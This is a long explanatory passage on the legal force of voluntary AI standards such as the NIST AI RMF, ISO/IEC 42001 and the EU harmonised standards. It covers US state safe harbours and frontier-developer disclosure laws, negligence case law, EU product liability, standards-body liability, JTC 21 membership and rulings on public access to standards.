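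The Texas Act does not specify who has to prove the defence. A court would probably put the burden on the company, as courts usually do with defences. Colorado's 2024 Act did so expressly.

### Montana: a duty to consider standards

Montana requires less. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company that lets such a system control critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest NIST AI RMF, an ISO standard or another recognised framework.

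A power company could read the NIST AI RMF, reject most of it for good reasons and still comply. To show a violation, the state would have to prove that the policy was unreasonable or that the company ignored every recognised framework. A plan that the company prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance, so some companies may not need a separate policy.

The rule has other weaknesses. It calls for the policy "after deploying the system", although much risk management should happen before deployment. The code also refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an earlier version of the bill required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. Lawmakers removed that requirement and kept the policy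 requirement, which is much easier to satisfy on paper.

### Frontier developers must explain themselves

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" several subjects, starting with "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

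This clause does not name NIST or ISO, and a California State Assembly analysis confirms that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it uses the NIST AI RMF for some decisions and its own methods for the rest. It might even comply by explaining why it considers existing standards unsuitable.

A developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it promises an ISO/IEC 42001 audit every year and skips one, it breaks California law, even though no statute required the audit. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq. The developer can drop the promise, but if the change is material, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

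This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to specific audits takes a legal risk, while one that writes "we consider relevant international standards" takes almost none. The law partly offsets this by making the frameworks public, so customers and journalists can compare them. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which could apply to a developer that presents a certificate for one product as covering all of them. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

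New York's wording is slightly stronger. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards. A developer that violates its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

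New York also comes closest to incorporation by reference. Developers normally have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. A state office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and developers can then choose to follow that text instead. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal text violates New York law, so a voluntary federal document could become binding on developers that opt into it. An ISO standard would not qualify unless a federal text adopted it. California's SB 53 also lets a state office designate federal texts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

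Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that developers' frameworks must explain their compliance with industry safety standards. DLA Piper (2026) found the three states' laws very similar in substance, though this provision may sound stricter than California's clause. The exception is that Illinois requires outside audits, starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditors will need something to check against, so a developer's written commitments on standards could matter more in Illinois than elsewhere.

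| State | Legal role of standards | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Defence to tort claims over data breaches | In force |
| Colorado (2024 Act) | Support for a presumption and a defence | Not enforced; repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas | Condition for one form of defence | In force |
| Montana | A risk policy must consider them | In force |
| California | Developers must describe their approach to them | In force |
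| New York | Developers must describe in detail how they handle them | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Developers must explain how they comply with them | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Predictability or protection for paperwork?

Supporters argue that safe harbours make the law more predictable and encourage companies to take precautions. "Reasonable care" is vague, so a small company may not know what a court will expect. A list of accepted frameworks gives it somewhere to start.

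The incentive depends on how likely the defence is to succeed. Suppose an Ohio business expects a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $5 million in tort claims, an average of $100,000 a year. Conforming to a recognised framework would cost it an extra $60,000 a year. If the defence were certain to succeed, conforming would be worth the money even if it prevented no breaches. If the defence had only a 50% chance of success, it would save the business an average of $50,000 a year, less than the cost of conforming.

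A framework without a pass mark therefore weakens the case for a safe harbour. An honest company can't be sure it has done enough, and a careless one can produce extensive paperwork and argue that it has. In Texas, it is also unclear what the defence requires.

A safe harbour can reward mere paperwork, depending on its design. Colorado's defence required the company to find and cure the violation, so written policies alone would not have been enough. It also left injured people free to sue. Ohio's defence is riskier for the public because it can defeat the claims of people whose data was stolen, although the business has to show that it followed its programme and didn't just write one. A legislature that wants a safe harbour for AI would do better to copy Colorado's conditions, preferably with clearer drafting.

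Others prefer public disclosure to safe harbours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for aligning with existing standards instead of inventing new ones, but notes that the field still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. Until such standards exist, a developer can comply with SB 53's clause on standards while reporting little.

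### When someone else can change the text

A law that refers to the latest version of a standard lets the organisation that writes the standard change the law's effect without a vote by the legislature. Colorado and Montana refer to the "latest version" of NIST's AI RMF, and Texas refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile.

Suppose Colorado had kept its 2024 Act and NIST had deleted the subcategory on fairness testing from its framework in the revision the White House has ordered. A company could have complied with the latest version of the framework without testing for bias, and used that compliance as part of its defence to a discrimination charge. A federal agency would have changed what Colorado law rewarded, possibly against the wishes of the state's lawmakers.

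ISO/IEC 42001 raises a similar problem, since a state legislature has no vote at ISO either.

The objection is strongest against incorporation by reference, because a change in the standard then creates new legal duties. It is weaker when following the standard only gives a company a defence. If NIST makes its framework stricter, a Texas company can ignore the change without breaking the law, although it may lose some protection. The objection is weaker still against California's law, which leaves developers to choose their standards and explain the choice.

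A legislature can avoid the problem by naming a dated edition, such as version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF, but the edition will go out of date, and lawmakers may be slow to replace it. Ohio compromised by referring to the current version of each framework but giving businesses a year to adapt when a revision appears. Texas has no such transition period, so a company that complied with the old profile could lose its defence as soon as NIST published a stricter one.

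Ohio's grace period helps businesses but does not protect the public from a weaker revision. New York addresses that risk by requiring its state office to withdraw a designation if the federal text no longer meets the state's conditions. Colorado's 2024 Act let companies use the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 for the defence without an equivalence test, but any other framework had to be shown to be at least substantially equivalent to the Act. Applying that test to every framework, and repeating it after each revision, would have answered most of the objection.

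### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could preempt, or override, these state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026, and bills on frontier AI were still pending. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argued that California, New York and Illinois had created essentially a national framework without federal action.

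The president has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to identify and challenge those that may violate free speech rights or unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). The order does not repeal any state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

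A free speech challenge would be a greater threat to a duty to explain than to a safe harbour. California and New York require developers to publish statements about standards, whereas claiming the defence in Texas is optional. The government could still challenge the Texas Act's bans, and without them the defence would serve no purpose.

Federal policy remains voluntary. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, and rules out mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that keeping such arrangements indefinitely could lead to a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

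New York could turn some future federal guidance into an enforceable duty, but probably not this review. Its law accepts only documents with rules for reporting safety incidents that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and the review concerns models that companies have not yet released. The October 2026 guidance on training AI agents is a closer match because it covers incidents and tells companies to notify the government. It would still have to meet that requirement, and a developer would have to choose to follow it.

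## Can a voluntary standard bind a company when no statute mentions it?

A voluntary standard can help decide a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it, because courts treat standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A company can also bind itself to a standard by agreeing to it in a contract or publicly claiming to follow it. For AI, most of this is still a forecast, since no court or regulator appears to have relied on the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 to decide how careful a company should have been.

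### The tugs without radios

Negligence law requires a company to take as much care as a reasonable company would in the same situation. Lawyers call this the standard of care, though it isn't a document. A judge or jury works it out for each case, partly by looking at what others in the same business do.

*The T.J. Hooper* is the classic American case on how much common practice counts. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter on the way because of radio forecasts. These two missed the forecasts because their radios, which belonged to the crew, did not work. According to Whitney's edited text of *The T.J. Hooper*, only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

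In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owner, writing, "Courts must in the end say what is required." He reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

Hand did not need this principle to decide the case. He found that there was "no custom at all" on radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't. He thought a court could, in that situation, say that the tugs with radios were right.

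This narrower point may matter more for AI, where some companies take a precaution and others don't. But a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it would obviously have helped. A claimant would find it much harder to show the same things about an AI management system.

### When a jury may see a standard

A jury can be shown a published standard even if the defendant never adopted it. In 1994, a nine-year-old girl in South Carolina broke her leg on a school's monkey bars, which the school had altered so that children walked on top of them. Her lawyers wanted to show the jury two sets of voluntary playground guidelines, one from a federal agency and one from the standards organisation ASTM. The trial judge excluded the guidelines because the school district had not adopted them, and the jury found for the district.

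In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), the South Carolina Supreme Court granted a new trial to a girl who had sued a school district for negligence over playground equipment. It held that safety standards are generally admissible in a negligence case as evidence of the care required, although they do not have the force of law. Her expert only had to show that the guidelines were in effect at the time and applied to school playgrounds. One judge dissented because he saw no proof that the guidelines applied to equipment already installed.

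An expert could probably say as much about the NIST AI RMF, which has been in effect since January 2023 and is meant for organisations of every kind. The dissenting judge's objection would also come up. A company might argue that the framework offered little guidance on a model the company had released years earlier, although NIST expects organisations to keep monitoring their systems.

Some courts refuse such evidence in strict liability claims, where a seller must pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. In Pennsylvania, a man who fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold sued the manufacturer, Werner. The company wanted to prove that the scaffold met federal safety rules and a national standard, but the trial judge excluded this evidence. Werner's lawyers also had to cover the certification stickers before the jurors inspected a scaffold. The jury awarded $2.5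 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Justice Mundy upheld the exclusion of compliance evidence. Pennsylvania courts see compliance as evidence that the manufacturer was careful, which is irrelevant to whether the product was defective. They also worry that a whole industry may share the same bad design, much as Hand did about tug operators.

Only three justices joined the opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, according to DLA Piper (2024), and Chief Justice Todd (2023) dissented. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* reports that only one other state has such a rule. In most of the country, an AI developer could at least show the jury that it followed a standard.

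### Why following a standard settles so little

A party allowed to show the jury a standard can still lose the case. Suppose a company tests an AI fall detector for care homes on 1,000 staged falls, 900 by people who were walking and 100 from wheelchairs. It detects 882 of the walking falls and 70 of the wheelchair falls, or 95.2% overall, just above the company's own minimum of 95%. The company releases the detector. It then misses a wheelchair user's fall, and she lies injured on the floor all night.

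The company can show that it followed the NIST AI RMF, because it set a limit, tested the product and kept records. But according to those records, the detector missed 30% of falls from wheelchairs. The jury has to decide whether a careful company would have sold it to care homes without warning them of this, and the framework doesn't settle that question.

If the company never separated the results by group, the woman's lawyers could point to NIST's warning that metrics can miss differences between groups. That would give them a specific precaution that experts had recommended and the company had skipped. The company could correctly reply that NIST lets users choose which parts of the framework to apply, but a jury might still want to know why it left out that precaution.

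Departing from a standard often hurts a company in court more than complying helps it. A standard is usually a minimum for ordinary cases, so even if the company complied, a claimant can argue that her case was not ordinary. If the company departed from the standard, she can point to the precaution it omitted instead of having to devise and defend one herself. She still has to prove that the precaution would have prevented her injury.

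Compliance may be more useful against punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc finds that courts have often treated compliance as a sign of good faith. Exceptions include a company that met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. The fall detector company could easily end up in the same position. NIST asks organisations to document remaining risks for buyers and users, and a company that documents them but tells nobody has created evidence against itself.

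### Is there a settled custom for AI?

A voluntary AI standard probably cannot yet bind a company when no statute mentions it. Some large AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but their certification alone does not establish an industry custom. Even Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI governance, does not say that the NIST AI RMF is already the industry standard. Its *Preparing for High-Risk AI Uses, California Deadlines, and Federal Interest* describes the framework as "quickly becoming the industry standard".

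Fryc goes further and writes that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but names no decision that does so. All but one of the cases cited in the post are older than NIST's framework, and they concern products and places such as playgrounds, cars and cruise ships. The exception is a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, cited to show that people are suing over chatbots as defective products. Elsewhere Fryc writes more cautiously that these frameworks "can" be used this way, which is a fair reading of the older cases.

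The forecast is still reasonable. According to the trade publication Forkast, claimants' lawyers already routinely cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as a benchmark for accepted security practice. Nothing stops them from trying to use voluntary AI standards the same way.

Even universal adoption of the NIST AI RMF would create only a limited industry custom. It would show that careful companies set limits, test their systems and write down the results, but not where they set the limits. A court would need other evidence for that, such as the error rates of competing products.

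### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU is about to make it easier to sue over defective software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

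The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It therefore suits the woman with the fall detector much better than an applicant whom ranking software rejects. It does not cover losing a chance at a job, so the applicant would normally have to rely on discrimination law.

The woman would still have to prove that the detector was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The directive helps her in several ways:

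- If she shows that the detector broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective.
- If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court again presumes a defect.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect is likely. The Council of the European Union (2024) explains in the directive's recitals that she would not have to explain how the AI works.

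The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The first presumption applies only when a mandatory requirement has been breached. Ignoring a voluntary standard is not such a breach, so the woman would have to show a breach of the law behind the standard. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. The AI Act's rules on event logs do not apply yet, so for now she would need to find a breach of some other safety law.

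Following a standard is not a full defence either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A fall detector could satisfy every written rule and still fail the second test if it missed 30% of falls from wheelchairs. A court must consider relevant safety requirements, but only as one factor among others.

The company could escape liability by proving that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This narrow exemption would apply if the law had required the company to build the detector in the dangerous way, but a voluntary standard is not a legal requirement. The draft European standard on risk management would be an especially weak defense because it lets the provider choose how much risk to accept.

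A harmonised standard that carries a presumption of conformity would help the company more, because it could make a breach of the AI Act harder to prove. But the presumption does not cover the separate question of whether the detector was as safe as people could expect.

The power to order disclosure makes good records more valuable to both sides. A risk management file could show a court that the company considered falls from wheelchairs and had a sound reason for its design, or that an engineer raised the problem and a manager ignored it.

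### Contracts, tenders and insurance

A contract can make a standard binding without any argument about what a reasonable company would do. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, the contract for carrying the coal excused the barge owners if they used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy. The court therefore had to decide what was reasonable, and it found that the owners had barely checked the pumps.

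A clause that requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to apply. Suppose an employer's contract with the ranking firm requires a valid, accredited certificate covering the ranking software for the whole term. If the firm lets the certificate lapse, the employer only has to prove the lapse to show a breach. The employer might then be able to end the contract, but it would have to prove a loss to recover much money.

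The clause needs to name the software, because a firm required only to be "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" could comply with a certificate for a different department. A rejected applicant usually could not enforce the clause, because the applicant is not a party to the contract.

Public buyers can put the same kind of condition in a tender. The South Carolina school district required bidders for new playground equipment to meet both sets of guidelines. Its purchasing coordinator testified, "That's normally the standard we use to ensure that we purchase safe equipment." The district then argued that the guidelines did not apply to its old equipment, but the court found that argument untenable. A government agency that requires its suppliers to meet ISO/IEC 42001 but ignores the standard when it builds its own AI could face a similar challenge.

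Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a widely available exclusion for generative AI, form CG 40 47 from the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. It removes cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI, with no exception for a company that follows a standard. Insurers could still reward companies for following a standard, and a certificate might help a company persuade its insurer to leave the exclusion out.

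### Being held to a public claim

A company can also face legal action if it misleads customers about its compliance with a standard. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, including misleading claims about things that matter to customers. The regulator does not have to prove that the product hurt anyone.

Some claims are much easier to disprove than others. If the ranking firm advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that it doesn't have, the case against it is simple. If it has one but advertises "certified software", the claim is arguably misleading because the certificate covers the firm's management system, not its software. "We follow the NIST AI RMF" would be the hardest claim to challenge because it commits the firm to so little. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer the least informative claim, as they do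 under California's SB 53.

Claimants can also cite the same statements in a negligence case. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, warns that they may present a company's AI policies and public promises as a duty the company set for itself and then failed to meet. It advises companies to keep adopting policies but make them realistic and put them into practice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Both pieces of advice make sense for companies, but the second could leave the public with fewer commitments to rely on.

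### Can someone sue the standards body?

People injured by a poor standard have sued the organisation that wrote it, with mixed results. The leading cases concern the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which set voluntary standards for screening donated blood.

William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. Blood banks could have screened blood with a hepatitis test instead, because many people at high risk of AIDS would have tested positive. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) had declined to recommend it. A jury found the association negligent and 30% responsible for damages of $1.35 million, so its share was $405,000.

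Writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), Justice Pollock upheld the verdict against the association. The association had never handled the blood, but it dominated standard-setting in the industry, inspected its members and invited hospitals and patients to rely on it. The director of the local blood bank called its standards "basically the Bible" and testified that his staff would have used the test if the association had recommended it. Pollock also noted that the association had made its decision in closed meetings and represented an industry with a financial interest in the outcome.

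The one dissenting judge agreed that the association owed patients a duty but thought it should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith. The association's role was much like a government regulator's, and no government agency had recommended the test either.

A California court reached the opposite result in a case about a transfusion given less than four months after Snyder's. The patient was a baby who needed heart surgery. In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks*, Presiding Justice Kremer (1999) held that the association owed him no duty of care in setting its standards. Experts had disagreed about the hepatitis test, and some feared it would attract infected people who wanted to find out whether they had AIDS. There was also no evidence that the test would have excluded this donor.

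Kremer distinguished an earlier case that held a plumbing association responsible for keeping pipes on its approved list after it found them defective. That association had inspected a particular product, whereas the AABB was being sued over its professional judgement about what to recommend.

Courts have not clearly settled on either view. A New York court followed New Jersey in *Weigand v. University Hosp. of New York University Medical Center*, but the California Court of Appeal's *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* includes a separate opinion arguing that the association did owe a duty. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) asked whether an association should face such claims at all when its members adopt a standard voluntarily. Pollock would answer that an industry can depend on a standard in practice even when it is formally voluntary. Crowell & Moring considers it far more common for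 claimants to use a standard against a company than to sue the association behind it.

For now, a claim against ISO over ISO/IEC 42001 would look more like the California case. ISO does not inspect AI companies, and experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. Because the standard lets each company choose its own tests and limits, a claimant would also struggle to prove that better wording would have prevented the harm. A certification body that overlooked a serious failure would be in a position closer to the plumbing association's, although it would have examined a management system rather than a product.

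The position could change if one body came to dominate AI safety and rejected a well-supported test to save its members money. Vague wording would not necessarily protect such a body, since the AABB lost in New Jersey over a test it left out. NIST has further protection as a government agency. Federal law generally bars negligence claims over the government's policy decisions, which would probably include NIST's decision not to set a pass mark.

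## Who takes part in writing the standards, and who may read them?

Companies, consultancies, public authorities, universities and campaign groups send people to JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards, but outsiders can't check how many each sends because the committee meets in private and does not publish its experts' employers. Under a 2024 court ruling, the European Commission has to release a harmonised standard on request once it has cited that standard in the Official Journal. Whether the public has any right to see the committee's minutes is unsettled.

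### Who attends, and what it costs them

According to ETUC, 195 people were eligible to answer when JTC 21 surveyed its members and observers in spring 2025. Companies take part through their national standards body. Four organisations (SBS, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC) have a recognised role under EU law, and the EU pays them to take part in standards work of all kinds, including on AI. The table is based on the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman.

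| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

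Large technology companies do not hold every important post. The convenor of the group that drafted prEN 18228 and EN 18286 comes from a small-business organisation, although small firms that sell AI have commercial interests too. Some campaign groups outside this arrangement are also active, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online.

The main cost of taking part is time. Between the start of 2026 and mid-March, JTC 21 scheduled at least these meetings, according to ETUC:

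- three days in Delft on the bias and dataset standards
- four days on the standards for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness
- one day on the skills an AI ethicist needs
- five days in London on EN 18286
- three days for the full committee.

That makes 16 days in under 11 weeks, not counting reading time. Reading the countries' comments on EN 18286 alone would take 43 hours at two minutes each. People could join several of the meetings online, which saves on travel, and few experts try to follow everything. But a large company can assign an employee to this work, while a rights group with a staff of five would have to give up other work to do it.

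Fees depend on the country. BSI does not charge its committee members, but DIN asks most organisations for an annual contribution. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU grants mostly cover what the four recognised organisations spend, but that these organisations still struggle with the long process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standards.

### Two counts of one committee

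Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies dominated JTC 21. A few months later, the committee's own survey seemed to find the opposite.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| People counted | 143 members | 146 of 195 members and observers |
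| Who chose the categories | Outside researchers | The committee |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and universities, or independent |

Both results could be right if they classify consultants differently. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public authorities and campaign groups. A researcher who counts the consultants as industry would put industry's share at 55%. If the consultants instead describe themselves as independent in a survey, 60% of members would appear to come from outside industry. Either label could be right, since a consultant might work for AI companies all year or have no client with an interest in the standard. Readers can't tell which applies without knowing who the clients are, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants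 to disclose them.

The 49 people who did not answer the survey could also change the result. If the majority was the smallest possible, 74 of the 146 respondents, the other 72 would be from industry. If all 49 nonrespondents also worked for companies or consultancies, industry would make up 121 of the 195 people, or 62%. If none of them did, its share would be 37%. ETUC acknowledges that the results may not be representative, but the Commission left out this caveat when it cited the survey to the Ombudsman.

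The committee's online platform lists each expert only under the national body that appointed them, so it doesn't show who employs them. An engineer appointed by the Irish body appears as an Irish expert whether she works for a university in Cork or an American cloud company. The Commission has no official figures of its own.

Industry is probably the largest single group in JTC 21, given how close the two counts are once consultants are excluded. This does not show that industry controls the committee, because headcounts are as poor a measure of companies' influence as of countries'. For the same reason, a majority from outside industry would not prove that the committee was balanced.

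### Should a private committee make choices about rights?

The objection to JTC 21 goes beyond who attends. Some of its choices look technical but decide whom the law protects. Suppose the firm with the ranking software tests it on 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups:

| Group | Shortlisted |
|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 20 |
| Men over 50 | 40 |
| Women under 50 | 40 |
| Women over 50 | 20 |

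Suppose a firm's hiring software shortlists 30% of men and 30% of women. It also shortlists 30% of applicants under 50 and 30% of those over 50, but a woman over 50 is half as likely to be shortlisted as a man over 50. If a standard required the firm to test for sex and age only separately, the tests would miss this gap. Deciding whether to require a combined test takes statistical expertise, because small groups give unreliable results. It also means deciding how much protection older women should get, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide that.

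In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about high-risk systems as well as technical ones. The consumer organisation ANEC argues that standards should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. It wants the Commission to write clearer requests for standards and to keep final responsibility for whether a standard respects the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

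The European Commission gave the Ombudsman two main replies. First, it said that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how AI products work, and most of them are in industry. The Commission also thought it reasonable for companies to help write the standards because they are the main users. Second, it said that private experts do not make the final decision, because the Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

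Companies' expertise is a good reason to include them in writing the standards, but it doesn't justify letting them outnumber everyone else. It is also little help in deciding how much discrimination is tolerable, because an AI developer is no more expert on that question than a trade unionist.

The review is a safeguard, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements and was developed properly. If Article 10 of the AI Act can be read as allowing separate tests for sex and age, the committee's choice between separate and combined tests could be treated as technical content. ANEC's proposal for a permanent assessment team from several disciplines would help, because a discrimination lawyer is more likely than an engineer to notice what the choice involves.

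Lawmakers could close most of the gap by making such choices themselves, which they mostly declined to do in the AI Act.

### A cracked youth centre and the status of standards

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have weakened the idea that standards are purely private documents. In the earlier case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder paid for repairs and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. Part of the case depended on a harmonised standard for this kind of stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret it.

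The Court first had to decide whether it could interpret the standard at all. Its reasoning ran roughly like this:

1. The Court can interpret acts of EU institutions, and CEN, which wrote the standard, is a private association.
2. But the Court can also interpret measures that other bodies adopt to implement EU law.
3. The standard was such a measure. The Commission had requested it under a directive on construction products, supervised the work and published a reference to the finished text.
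4. That publication gave the standard a legal effect, because products that met it benefited from a presumption of conformity.
5. The standard therefore formed part of EU law, and the Court could interpret it.

The ruling's practical effect was narrower than this suggests. The Court held that the presumption of conformity did not bind an Irish judge deciding, in a contract dispute, whether the stone was of merchantable quality. A court might treat an AI standard similarly if an employer sued the ranking firm for breach of contract.

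The ruling had more effect on the Commission, because the Court relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. The Commission has since tightened its requests for standards and issued guidance to the officials who check the finished ones. It now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. This may have made it stricter about which standards it accepts, because a badly drafted one could now lead to a lawsuit over EU law.

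### The right to read a cited standard

If a standard is part of the law, it is hard to justify charging people to read it. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know tested this in 2018. They asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the standards. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

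The Court of Justice reversed that decision in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). EU rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold a text to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an "overriding public interest" requires disclosure. The Court found such an interest because it had already held that cited standards form part of EU law, and it reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to the law. People need to know their rights and duties, and a parent may want to check whether a toy meets the standard its maker claims to follow. The Commission therefore had to release all four standards.

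The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. People can use the ruling to obtain a copy from the Commission, but they might not have permission to put it on a website.

Access to the AI standards now depends on citation. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and at that time it had cited none under the AI Act. By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 is now part of EU law and prEN 18228 is not. The ruling doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, even in its European edition, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. A rejected applicant could therefore ask to read the standard for the ranking firm's quality system, but would have to buy ISO/IEC 42001, the better-known standard for the firm's AI management system. The NIST AI RMF is free to everyone.

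### Who pays if standards are free?

Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that under the Court's rulings standards should be public, free and accessible, according to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). The Commission's October proposal to reform the standards system would require free access by law and create dedicated repositories for standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness. Readers would no longer have to file a request and wait for an official to answer.

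In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court over its decision to release harmonised standards based on their texts. They cite copyright and the income that sales bring to the standards system. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 itself, so the dispute doesn't directly affect that standard. It could affect ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on event logs that SC 42 is leading work on and JTC 21 is adopting in parallel. ETUC expects that standard to support part of the AI Act if the Commission approves it.

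National standards bodies use sales of standards to help pay for the staff who run committees, and Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, has asked for a "financially viable" solution. If the bodies made standards free and replaced the lost income with higher fees for experts, more people could read the standards but fewer could afford to help write them. Public money would avoid this but make the bodies more dependent on the European Commission.

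In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The post lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the revision.

### American courts took another route

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about whether copyright allows someone who already has a copy of a standard to publish it after a law has adopted it.

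In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court sided with a man who had posted the building codes of two small Texas towns. Both towns had enacted a model code written by a private organisation. The court held that once a town enacts such a code, anyone may copy the text of the law.

A different appeals court reached a narrower result in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023). Three standards organisations had sued the non-profit that later won the European case, because it had posted standards that American laws incorporated by reference. The court ruled that posting the standards without charge, so that people could read the law, was "fair use", an exception to copyright. It did not hold that the organisations had lost their copyright, and a company that sold the same texts could not count on the same result.

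The Supreme Court has addressed a related question once, in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), where it held that Georgia could not claim copyright in the official notes to its laws because they were the work of the legislature. That rule depends on who wrote the text, so it does not directly apply to a standard written by a private committee.

American law therefore protects some people who publish a standard, but readers there may find that nobody has posted it. EU law requires the Commission to provide a standard, though a European who obtains it this way may not be free to post it.

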